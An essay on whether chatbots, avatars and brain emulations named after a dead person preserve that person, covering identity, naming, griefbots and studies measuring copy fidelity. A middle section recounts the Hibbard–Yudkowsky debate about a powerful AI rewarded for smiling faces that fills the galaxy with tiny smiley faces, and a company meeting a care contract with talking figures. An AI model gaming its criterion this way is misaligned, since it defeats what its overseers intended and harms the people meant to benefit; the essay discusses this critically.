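# Whether a Simulated or Virtual Copy Preserves the Person It Is Named After

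## What it means to say that a copy preserves someone

A virtual copy of a person is a picture, figure or program that somebody bases on a particular human being, or simply names after one, and presents as a continuation of them. The simplest takes a minute to make, while the most ambitious, a working computer model of one person's whole brain, does not exist yet. People who make or own such copies often say that the copy preserves the person, and companies already sell copies on that promise. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) quotes a firm called Eternos as saying that a customer's "essence lives on in perpetuity". Whether such a claim is true depends on what the copy is and on what "preserve" means, which the people who make the claim rarely explain.

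Take an invented case. A woman called Mara has died and her body is gone. Something that bears her name exists on a computer, and its custodian, meaning whoever holds and runs it, tells her daughter: "We have preserved Mara." The daughter asks to see. What she finds could be any of five things:

- (A) a smiley-face icon with the label "Mara";
- (B) a figure with Mara's face that walks around a virtual village and follows a script;
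- (C) a chatbot that a company built from her letters and from interviews she gave;
- (D) a computer model of her brain, which technicians built from a scan and now run;
- (E) the same model after someone edited it so that it is always content.

The custodian could say the same sentence about all five. Mara is the original, the human being the copies come from or are named after. "Copy" here means any of the five candidates, whatever its quality, so even the icon counts as one.

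### How each copy comes about, and which ones exist

To make the icon, someone picks a yellow face from a menu and types "Mara" under it. The icon represents Mara but reproduces none of her mental life.

The village figure takes more work to make, but it is still a stand-in. Similar figures exist. In 2020 the South Korean broadcaster MBC showed a mother meeting a virtual figure of her daughter Na-yeon, who had died at seven. According to Road to VR's *Mother Meets Recreation of Her Deceased Child in VR*, the production used photogrammetry (which turns photographs into a three-dimensional shape), motion capture and virtual reality. A richer script can bring a figure closer to the person. The Cold Takes blog essay *Digital People FAQ* starts with the American football player Jerry Rice in a 1997 video game, where his figure runs, drops the ball and takes tackles roughly as Rice would. It then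 imagines designers improving the figure until it jokes with its virtual children and files its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would. According to the essay, the figure would then have a mind that works like his. Mara's figure is far less developed, and waves at the neighbours because an animator decided that villagers wave.

The chatbot is a digital duplicate, an AI model that someone builds from a person's records to answer as that person would. The cheapest method needs no training. A user describes the dead person to a general-purpose language model and tells it to speak as them. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 bereaved people. Each filled in a short survey about someone they had lost, an operator gave the description to GPT-4 with an instruction to reply in the first person, and the participant chatted with it for about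 twenty minutes. In another chat, the system talked about the dead person in the third person, like a family archivist. Jed Brubaker, one of the team, says in CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* that a single prompt on a free account yields a "reasonable, although thin" representation. Paid services add a voice or a moving face, and one of them, re;memory, charges $24 a month for three avatars. Mara's duplicate would be one of the more detailed ones, because it would draw on decades of letters. As Morris and Brubaker (2024) explain in *Generative Ghosts*, a memorial page only gives access to what the person left, while a duplicate also produces new material.

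Those new sentences distinguish an emulation from a duplicate. An emulation, or upload, is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish it from a simulation by its internal workings. Let a brain have a state x(t) that changes under input I by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let its outward behaviour be O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a relabelling of the states. A chatbot that imitated Mara's letters perfectly would match her written outputs but could still run on a rule entirely different from f.

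Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, show why this matters with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory in its copied state or report that it has none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the brain that wrote it. Mara's letters and interviews are in effect a longer diary, so they reduce the problem but don't remove it.

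To make an emulation, technicians would chemically preserve the brain after death, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image every section, typically with an electron microscope. Software would then trace the neurons, and people would correct its errors. The procedure destroys the brain and yields mainly a wiring map, which does not show how the neurons behave. Modellers would therefore also want recordings of the brain's activity made while the person was alive.

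Nobody can make such a copy of a human being. Scientists can map every connection between the 302 neurons of a certain roundworm, but a human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* puts a full map at that level far beyond present technical and economic reach. The boldest claims so far concern the fruit fly. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. Its brain model rests on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how crude that model is. Every neuron gets the same threshold and time constant, and one global number, which the modellers found by trial and error, scales the strength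 of every connection. The model produces simple behaviours, but a wiring map lacks the true strength and delay of each synapse. Discussing the virtual flies that spread online in September 2026, Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map would probably leave out even more of a person, because a fly's wiring drives much of what it does, whereas much in mammalian cortex depends on learning. What Mara learned in her lifetime is most of what anyone would want from a copy of her.

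Even the optimistic *Building Brains on a Computer*, from Asimov Press, expects it to take up to a few decades before a human brain runs on a computer. It argues that better microscopy and AI tracing could bring the cost of a mouse wiring map down to about $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate in the billions. Some projects with similar names have a different goal. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that will learn from some 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people. That would be a model of human brains in general, not of a particular person.

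The always-content emulation needs everything the plain one needs, plus more knowledge of how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that one could copy a brain part by part while understanding little of what the parts do together. Keeping Mara always content without changing anything else about her would take much more of that understanding. People already make such edits to chatbots. Muldoon's *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?* describes a young Chinese woman, known as Roro, who built a public chatbot of her dead mother. In Roro's childhood, her mother's care had often been followed by criticism. Roro altered the story as she worked on the chatbot, making it gentler and more attentive than her real mother, and found this healing.

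### Four claims in one sentence

"We have preserved Mara" can mean that the copy on the computer is Mara, and that she did not come to an end. It can mean that whatever she valued about living on is still available, whether or not the copy is her. It can also mean only that information about her survives, or that the copy honours her memory, as a gravestone or a scholarship might. A grieving daughter is likely to understand it in the first sense, though the copy's custodian may have evidence only that information about her mother has been well kept.

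Preserving information about a person is very different from preserving someone to talk to. The American company Nectome works on preserving brains by chemical fixation and cold, on the hypothesis that future technology could recover some of the information in them. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* makes clear that the method does not keep a brain working. If the hypothesis is right, a stored brain could hold far more of Mara than all her letters, but nobody could talk to it. The chatbot can hold a conversation even though it preserves much less of her. So how lively a copy seems is poor evidence of how much information it keeps.

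People can honour someone without making a copy. Jack Manning, first author of the study with the 16 bereaved people, told CBS News that his own family spent years on bake sales and charity runs to pay for a volunteer project in his sister's memory. People who do make a likeness may also want only to honour the person. According to the World Economic Forum's *Virtual Reality 'reunites' a mother and deceased daughter* (2020), Na-yeon's makers focused on remembering her instead of recreating her. If Mara's custodian meant the village figure only to honour her, it would be a little unfair to complain that the figure isn't Mara, unless the custodian also uses it to support a larger claim.

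It is harder to say what Mara wanted from living on, because people want to go on living for different reasons. If she had spent her last ten years on a dictionary of river names and mainly wanted it finished, a capable program might give her what she wanted. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski's *I Contain Multitudes* calls such a program a "project surrogate" and suggests that it would need the person's skills and commitments but probably not their intimate memories. A copy for the family, which the paper calls an heirloom, would need those memories above almost anything else. If Mara instead wanted to see her granddaughter grow up, it is not obvious that a copy which watches the girl grow up would fulfill that wish, unless the copy is Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* poses the general problem as a choice between continuing to exist and being annihilated and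 replaced by someone exactly like you. Philosophers disagree about what reason, if any, you would have to prefer one to the other.

### Being Mara and being just like her

That choice makes sense only if something can be exactly like you without being you, and everyday English uses "same" for both relations. In an example from Annoni and colleagues, two children may have the same bicycle and the same mother, though they have two matching bicycles and only one mother. Philosophers call the mother's case numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Things can be more or less alike, but numerical identity has no degrees. If one child paints her bicycle red, it no longer matches the other, but it is still the bicycle she had yesterday.

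Mara at seventy was very unlike Mara at seven, but she was one human being throughout. A copy could match her in every memory and habit, and the match still wouldn't show whether it was Mara or a second thing. Evidence of likeness alone therefore can't establish the custodian's largest claim, though theories of personal identity differ on whether the right sort of likeness with the right sort of history would be enough. The industry's favourite term, "twin", doesn't help its case because, as Annoni and colleagues point out, the word already assumes two individuals.

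The phrase "the same person" can also mislead. When people say that someone has not been the same person since an illness, they mean that she survived it and changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing this with the question of whether she still exists. Mara's daughter could meet the always-content emulation and say "that's not my mother". She might mean that her mother still exists but somebody has altered her character, which would be a terrible thing to do to her. She might instead mean that the emulation is not her mother at all.

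### Why the questions come in order

The sensible first question about any candidate is whether it does more than represent Mara. If it does, the next questions are, in order, how much of her it reproduces (its fidelity), whether anyone is conscious in it, whether that someone is Mara, and whether it keeps what mattered to her even if it is not her. After these come her consent, what people owe to the copy and to the bereaved, and finally the case of an AI that keeps all of humanity only as copies. Roughly, people can investigate the early questions by looking at how the copy works and what it does, while the later ones depend more on philosophical argument.

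Sandberg and Bostrom arranged their criteria for a successful emulation in levels. The lowest are a parts list and a complete scan. Next come a model that behaves like a human being in general and then one that behaves like a particular human being. The highest are filling the person's social role, having a mind, and being a continuation of the original. Sandberg and Bostrom left these highest criteria mostly unexamined because they considered them poorly understood and hard to test, and said it was not obvious how they related to one another.

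Because the relations are unclear, a candidate that fails one question does not automatically fail the rest. The icon fails nearly all of them. It reproduces nothing of Mara's mental life, so there is no reason to look for a conscious subject in it, although it may still honour her, and she might still have hated it. But suppose the technicians botch the brain scan and fill the gaps with average values from other people's brains. The result might be what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, which learns and behaves as human beings do without behaving like Mara. It fails as a copy of her, and hardly anyone would say that it is her. If it is conscious, though, it can presumably suffer, and a custodian who deleted it as a defective Mara might be killing someone. Cold Takes separates identity from moral concern for a similar reason. The essay answers "Sort of, but it doesn't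 really matter much" to the question of whether a digital copy of the author would be the author, and it refers readers who wonder whether to care about such a copy's bad experiences to its discussion of consciousness.

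## Why a name or a likeness is not enough

Most people would dismiss the icon and the village figure without an argument. An argument is still useful because a custodian may defend a much better copy, such as a chatbot, on the same two grounds, that it has her name and seems like her. If those grounds don't show that a smiley face preserves her, they don't show that a chatbot does either, and the chatbot's defenders will need other reasons.

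### What the label does

When the daughter asks about the icon, the custodian points to the word underneath. What did typing that word achieve?

On one theory of names, "Mara" refers to whoever fits most of the descriptions people associate with the name. Saul Kripke argued against this theory in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. If Hitler had spent his whole life quietly in Linz, he would still have been Hitler. If another man had then committed the crimes, he would have fitted the description, but he would not have been Hitler.

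Kripke's alternative is that a name refers through its history. Someone names a thing, and other people pick up the name, intending to use it for whatever their source used it for. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, illustrates this with his parents' dog, Randy. If Randy became famous online and a typo turned his name into "Candy" for later generations, "Candy" would still refer to him, so long as the chain of uses led back to the original naming. Without the intention to keep the source's reference, a speaker starts a new use of the name. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark, which acquires nothing else from the emperor.

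The custodian may have used the word as a caption, like the name under a photograph, in which case it refers to the woman who died and the icon merely stands for her. Or the custodian may have named the icon itself, in which case the icon is in the same position as the aardvark. Neither act puts anything of Mara into the icon.

The custodian could redefine "Mara" to mean whatever the company has labelled "Mara". Kripke gives an example of this move, in which a man who decides to use "Glunk" for the person he calls "Glunk" has not yet picked anyone out. Under the new definition, "We have preserved Mara" becomes true, but the daughter learns from it only that the company still has the thing it labelled.

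Names sometimes move to new bearers without anyone deciding that they should. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. In Michaelson's slightly simplified version of the story, Marco Polo heard the name from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but wrongly thought the place was an island. Mapmakers followed him, and around 1500 a Portuguese captain blown off course found a large island roughly where the maps showed one. The island has had the name ever since. Michaelson concludes that people can name a thing by accident, and that whether an utterance was a mistake or a naming can depend on what happens afterwards.

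The name "Mara" could shift in a similar way. If her family talks to the chatbot every Sunday for sixty years, her great-grandchildren may use "Mara" for the chatbot and need another phrase for the woman. That change would not by itself carry any part of her into the chatbot, just as no part of the mainland moved when the name "Madagascar" did.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose the same computer holds an icon for another dead woman, Ilse, who is fictional, like Mara. A technician swaps the two name tags. The face on the left is now labelled "Ilse" and the one on the right "Mara", but nothing else on the screen has changed.

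If the left-hand icon preserved Mara before the swap, either it stopped when the name tag changed or it still does. If it stopped, a technician could end her survival by retyping a word, or could have moved it to a picture of a teapot by labelling it with her name. If the icon still preserves her under Ilse's name, the tag was not what preserved her, and nothing else in the icon could.

If the technician swapped the tags on two emulations, one from a scan of Mara's brain and the other from a scan of Ilse's, this time people could find out. The emulation marked "Ilse" would answer questions about Mara's childhood but not about Ilse's. Its tag would be wrong, like a swapped label on a blood sample, because the copy has contents that the tag can misdescribe. A good further check is therefore to remove the tags and see whether anyone can work out which copy came from whom.

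*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they need to show. McDermott told them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* discusses another of his examples, a program that represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Neither node has anything inside it, so if random symbols replaced the English names, nobody could tell that the program was about happiness.

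The code of the village figure could be full of such names. It might have a routine called MISS_DAUGHTER and a number called CONTENTMENT, which a designer has set to 100. The routine only turns the figure's head towards the gate at six every evening, and the number only selects one of four smiles. They would do the same if they were renamed G1 and G2.

Mitchell thinks these names do harm even if programmers use them only as shorthand, because they mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how even experts think about their own systems. A bereaved daughter is easier to mislead than the experts, because she has a reason to want the name to be accurate.

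### What a likeness adds

Unlike the icon, the village figure has a face that Mara's daughter would recognize even without its tag. So perhaps a likeness can preserve a person even though a label can't.

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that likeness isn't enough even to make one thing a picture of another. If a portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles him, then he also resembles the portrait, but he doesn't represent it. Everything resembles itself perfectly, but very few things are pictures of themselves. Cars from the same assembly line also look alike, but one isn't a picture of the next.

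In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and isn't trying to draw anything. Putnam expected most people to agree, on reflection, that the ant has not depicted Churchill. He thought it would make no difference if the trail had spelled out Churchill's name.

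Unlike the ant's trail, the village figure represents someone, because somebody built it from Mara's photographs in order to show her. But that history makes it only a representation of her. An artist's sketch of Churchill could match the ant's trail line for line, and neither would contain any of his memories.

A closer likeness of the same kind wouldn't preserve Mara either. If she had an identical twin sister, the sister would look more like her than any figure could. Yet nobody would tell Mara's daughter that her mother had been preserved because her aunt was alive.

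Any two things are alike in some way, so "it's just like her" means little until the speaker says how. The village figure has a face shaped like Mara's, but an animator supplied its opinions. A copy that resembled her in what it remembered and how it made decisions would be a much stronger candidate for preserving her, and the village figure's failure doesn't rule it out.

### Meeting the criterion without the person

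A dispute about AI from the 2000s shows how a competent custodian might get this wrong, even though it may seem obvious.

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines learned into much more intelligent machines as their goal. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended an objection he had first raised two years earlier, that a powerful enough machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

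His reasoning starts from how such a machine learns. Its trainers show it photographs and mark the smiles as positive examples and the frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. Later the machine encounters a molecule-sized smiley face, which was not among the photographs. Two rules can fit all of the training examples equally well and still differ on whether the tiny face counts as a smile.

The number of candidate rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule answers yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining rules, so a million images reduce the exponent 2^65,536 by only a million. The machine's way of generalising determines which remaining rule it adopts, and that rule may not be the one its designers meant. Yudkowsky argues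 that people reject the tiny face at once because they know what they want the concept for, which the photographs did not show.

Hibbard (2006) objected in an email to Yudkowsky that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognition more accurate than any human's, which tiny smiley faces would not fool. He had also revised his proposal by 2004 so that the machine would keep relearning what humans and their happiness look like, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

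Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed with parts of both positions in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He thought happy faces were too shallow a goal, but also that intelligence depends on forming good abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would understand the difference between smiling faces and happy people. It might still fill the world with faces if that were its goal, but not by accident. Legg suspected that people could look inside such a machine, find its model of happiness and make that the goal without much difficulty.

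Yudkowsky answered that the problem remains even if the machine can tell things apart. The smile of someone with half their face burned away also looks different from an ordinary smile, and the machine still has to classify it as a smile or not. And if the designers had rewarded smiling faces, a machine that could distinguish them from happiness would still pursue the faces.

Hibbard and Legg have turned out to be right about recognition, since current AI models easily distinguish a cartoon smile from a contented person. But Legg's own concession leaves the other half of the objection unanswered. A machine's ability to tell the two apart doesn't help if both satisfy its criterion.

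The same thing can happen to an instruction to keep people safe. Suppose a town pays a company to look after forty elderly residents, including Mara. The contract requires that, for every name on the register, there is someone who answers to the name, has the right face, and says "fine" when a caller asks each morning. This works well while only the residents can meet the requirement. Once the company can make talking figures, forty figures can meet it too, without the risk of a fall. The company could then be paid for maintaining the figures instead of looking after the residents, even if everyone there knew the difference.

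Kripke's point about names explains what has gone wrong. "Keep these people" refers to the forty residents whatever happens to them, so it still covers Mara if she goes deaf, shaves her head and stops answering the door. "Keep whatever matches the register" covers anything that matches. For most of history the two instructions would have had the same result, because only Mara could match her entry, so people have had little practice telling them apart. Yudkowsky makes a related point about death. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece what to do about a patient on life support with a ruined brain, because nobody in ancient Greece was ever in that condition.

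Hibbard might say that the contract is a weak target. In a second email, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, a machine that recognises humans as accurately as any human does and keeps relearning this as they change. It would also score every dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill the miserable. This is an improvement, but it doesn't obviously solve the problem of copies. The penalty for a death applies only if the machine registers one, and a machine that accepts a figure as Mara will not register Mara's death. Hibbard also imagined humans taking on other physical forms while the machine still recognised them as human. That would be a kindness if the people were still there in the new form, but with a copy that is in doubt. The humans the machine already recognises also help to train its recognition, so any figures it had accepted could influence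 what it accepted next.

### A complete record that nobody runs

Someone might argue that a name and a face fail to preserve a person only because they leave out nearly everything about them, and that a complete description could be the person.

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981) describes a book that records Einstein's brain as it was when he died, with a page for every neuron. The numbers on each page specify when that neuron fires, which others it affects and how it changes with use. To ask Einstein something, a reader looks up how the spoken words would affect the cells of his ear, then follows the effects by hand from page to page until reaching the mouth movements that would produce his reply. Since the brain has 86 billion neurons, a reader who turned one page a second would need about 2,700 years to go through the book once.

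Suppose there is an edition for Mara, and it stays shut on a shelf. The book records one state of her brain and the rule for reaching the next one, but nobody is applying the rule. Nothing in the book is hearing a question or getting bored with the shelf. Printing a thousand copies would not give the world a thousand Maras. Engineers draw a similar line: as Annoni and colleagues explain, a dashboard display that updates from a car's sensors counts as a digital twin, while a static three-dimensional model does not, however precise it is. (The engineers' definition also requires a continuous stream of data from the original, which a dead woman can't supply.)

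Inactivity alone can't disqualify the book. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity can fall silent until they warm the patient up again. Hardly anyone would say that the patient stopped existing for half an hour. But the patient still has her own brain, which starts working again once it is warm and has blood, whereas the book does nothing until a reader carries out every step. How much this difference matters depends partly on whether a mind is an abstract pattern that any material could carry.

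The shut book seems best described as a possible means of restoring Mara, and only if two conditions hold. First, the book must be complete, which a wiring map alone would not be. Second, carrying out the rule must produce a mind, and some philosophers deny that simulating a process produces the process. If either condition fails, the book only describes Mara. If both hold, burning it might destroy her only chance of coming back, so its custodian should guard it far more carefully than any icon. Even then, the custodian shouldn't tell Mara's daughter that the shut book is her mother.

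### What portraits and gravestones keep

People who keep a photograph of a dead parent by the bed may find all of this irrelevant. Likenesses have kept the dead present in people's lives for thousands of years, and the people who made them did not mistake them for the dead. The Greek historian Polybius described Roman families who kept masks of their dead relatives at home. At a funeral, men who resembled the dead in height and build wore the masks and sat in a row on ivory chairs while a speaker recounted what each of the dead had done. Polybius thought nobody could watch this unmoved, and that it made young men want to earn the same honour.

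Michaelson is inclined to treat names as tools that let people think about things they have never seen and could not accurately describe. A gravestone bearing only "Mara" and two dates lets a great-grandchild wonder about the actual woman without knowing anything else about her.

Hofstadter's later book *I Am a Strange Loop* suggests a stronger defence. As Cass describes it in a review for *IEEE Spectrum*, Hofstadter holds that a brain can host a low-fidelity version of another person's mind, as may happen with a couple who have known each other intimately for years. If so, a widower carries something of his wife's mental life, and a portrait that keeps his memories fresh helps to sustain it. But the part of her that survives is then in his head and not in the portrait, which to a stranger would be only a picture of a woman.

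The case for memorials therefore supports the modest senses of "preserve". The icon and the figure can honour Mara's memory, and the figure also keeps some information about how she looked. If she mainly wanted to be remembered, they may even give her part of what she valued. But they are no evidence that she survived. The Romans wore the masks at funerals to commemorate people they knew were dead.

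Swapping the labels also has a different result for memorials. If a technician exchanged the names on two otherwise identical memorial plaques, each family would be honouring the wrong woman, because a plaque identifies the person almost entirely by name. The custodian who typed "Mara" under a yellow face has therefore made a memorial, though one that took little effort.

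## How to measure how much of a person a copy reproduces

Mara's icon can't answer questions, and her village figure has only the lines an animator wrote for it. Her chatbot can answer questions nobody asked her, so her daughter can sensibly ask how often it answers as Mara would have. Researchers have tested copies of living people this way for several years. The results depend heavily on which questions they ask and what they compare the copy with.

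### Building a digital duplicate

The company starts by collecting records. For Mara these are letters and interviews, while other projects use chat logs, questionnaires or search histories. Someone then has to sort the facts in them, because some predict far more about a person than others. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe how they did this for a copy of Turchin. His age, birthplace and native language help a lot in predicting how he will answer a question, but the name of his school literature teacher, which he recalls only when asked, helps very little.

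The next step is to get the records into a language model. One way is to put them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Turchin and Sitelew recommend including 100 to 500 main facts and a file of old chats that show how the person talks. Lesser memories go into a separate store that software searches when a question calls for them, a method called retrieval. A trivial memory in the main prompt tends to come up far too often, because the model processes the whole prompt every time. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model further on the person's writing, which changes the model's internal numbers.

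Finally, the person talks to the copy and corrects it, for example by fixing a fact or adding an instruction to be less rude. After about a month of this, Turchin estimated that his copy got 70% of the facts about his life right but only 20% of what he calls the "vibe", meaning his style and personality. He put its ability to produce original insights near zero. These are one man's rough estimates about his own copy, but it is plausible that facts are easier to copy than style and personality.

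Even a living person is an imperfect judge of their own copy. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes an experiment by the Berlin art collective Laokoon, which reconstructed a stranger's life from five years of her anonymised Google searches and filmed an actress performing it. When the woman met the actress, she found much of the reconstruction strikingly accurate, including how she had felt at various times. She ended the meeting when her memories began to mix with the performance and she could no longer tell which were true.

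Mara can no longer correct the chatbot. Unless the company had her do so while she was alive, the corrections will come from her daughter, and they will make the chatbot more like the mother her daughter remembers.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

Suppose the company did test the chatbot in time. A year before her death, Mara answered 100 multiple-choice questions, and two weeks later she answered them again. She gave the same answer to 80 of them. The chatbot, which had no access to her answers, matched her original choice on 68. The usual measure of fidelity divides one agreement rate by the other:

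copy's agreement with Mara / Mara's agreement with herself = 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

Dividing accounts for people misreading questions, changing their minds and answering differently on a bad day. It seems unfair to mark a copy down for failing to repeat answers that Mara herself didn't repeat.

A brochure could turn this into "85% Mara", which would be badly misleading. Suppose a much simpler program gives the commonest answer in the country to every question and matches Mara on 60. Its score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, although it contains no information about her at all. A better measure starts from that program and asks how much of the remaining distance the chatbot covers:

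(0.68 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40

With these invented numbers, decades of letters closed 40% of the gap between a chatbot with no information about Mara and one that matched her as well as she matched herself.

When someone's answers vary, dividing by self-agreement can also score a copy that always gives the same answer above one that reproduces the variation exactly. Suppose Mara, asked what she would like to drink, chose tea seven times in ten and coffee the other three, with no pattern. Two of her answers would agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A copy that always chose tea would agree with her 70% of the time and score 0.70 / 0.58, or about 1.2. A copy that chose at random in the same proportions as Mara would agree with her 58% of the time and score 1.

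The score also depends on which questions are asked. A questionnaire has to use questions that thousands of people can answer by ticking a box, so it can't easily cover what Mara told only her sister, or what she would say if her granddaughter joined a cult. The score therefore leaves out rare, private and new situations, which may be what her daughter wants to ask about.

### Could experts pick out the real Dennett?

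*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an early experiment that used human judges. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put the same ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four of the model's answers to each question, without picking the best ones, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

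The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answers 51% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the team had expected the experts to reach at least 80%. On two of the questions, the experts chose at least one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, none of the experts got all ten questions right, and the 98 ordinary participants, who took a shorter quiz, averaged 1.2 out of 5.

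This was impressive for a model that is primitive by today's standards. But the judges had to pick the answer that sounded most like Dennett, and a machine can write a convincing paragraph in favour of a view he would have rejected. The model also had a great deal of his published philosophy to learn from, whereas Mara mostly wrote to her relatives.

The gap between the experts and the ordinary participants is more useful for Mara's case. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, proposes scoring a copy by how far a judge does better than chance. If the judge has to choose between the original and the copy, the judge's advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|, and the copy's indiscernibility is 1 minus that advantage. A judge who is right half the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is right three-quarters of the time has an advantage of 0.5. A similar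 correction for five options gives the Dennett experts an advantage of (0.51 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.39, and the ordinary participants an advantage of about 0.05.

So strangers could barely tell the model from Dennett, while specialists could spot it much more easily. Brunet concludes that such a score depends on the judge and the test as well as the copy. Mara's chatbot might convince her postman for years but her daughter for only ten minutes. Brunet also knew of no study in which judges had talked to a copy for weeks or months, as a family would.

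### A thousand interviews

The 85% figure comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The team then gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The copies matched their originals on 68.85% of the questions. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers on 81.25%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.85. For copies based only on a person's age, gender, race and politics, the ratio was 0.71.

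In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The baseline matched people's answers 59.3% of the time and the interview copies 69.4%, while people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. The usual measure divides a method's agreement by people's agreement with themselves, which gives 0.87 for the interview copies and 0.75 for the baseline. The interview copies closed half of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised agreement to 72.8%, which closed two-thirds of the gap.

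That gain is hard to explain unless the copies contained something individual. Still, the team found that the transcripts stated the answer to only about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to think. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered agreement by only about two points, to 67.1%. If Mara's chatbot gives an opinion on the new bypass, it may well be the opinion typical of women of her age and politics, phrased as she would phrase it.

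The copies did much worse at predicting behaviour with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for instance, how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompted copies predicted people's choices better than a program that predicted the average choice for everyone, and the interviews didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves without showing how they act when incentives change. Letters probably have the same weakness, since few people write about the times they were unkind.

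### New questions

A survey that has run for decades is a fairly easy test, because a language model has probably read a lot about it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They took a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and gave the model all of a person's answers to create that person's copy. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation.

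Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the copy's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had copies that did too.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
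|---|---|---|
| The person's 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Copies given the 500 answers were not statistically significantly more accurate than copies given 14 facts such as age, income and religion, but their answers correlated better with those of the real people. Peng and colleagues explain that copies can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers. For example, if two women with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, the demographic copies might answer 3 for both. The fuller copies might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the women correctly but is still one point off for each. The improved correlation was still only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

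The copies' answers were also closer on average to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they copied. Anyone given the copies without names would have had trouble matching them to the right people. Where questions had correct answers, the copies tended to get them all right. If Mara was never sure whether the clocks went forward or back in October, a copy that always knows is less like her.

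In an earlier test, copies from this same panel scored 88% on the usual ratio, but they were not compared with copies that had only demographic facts. Even if the figure was accurate, a customer could not have learned from it how much the personal records had contributed.

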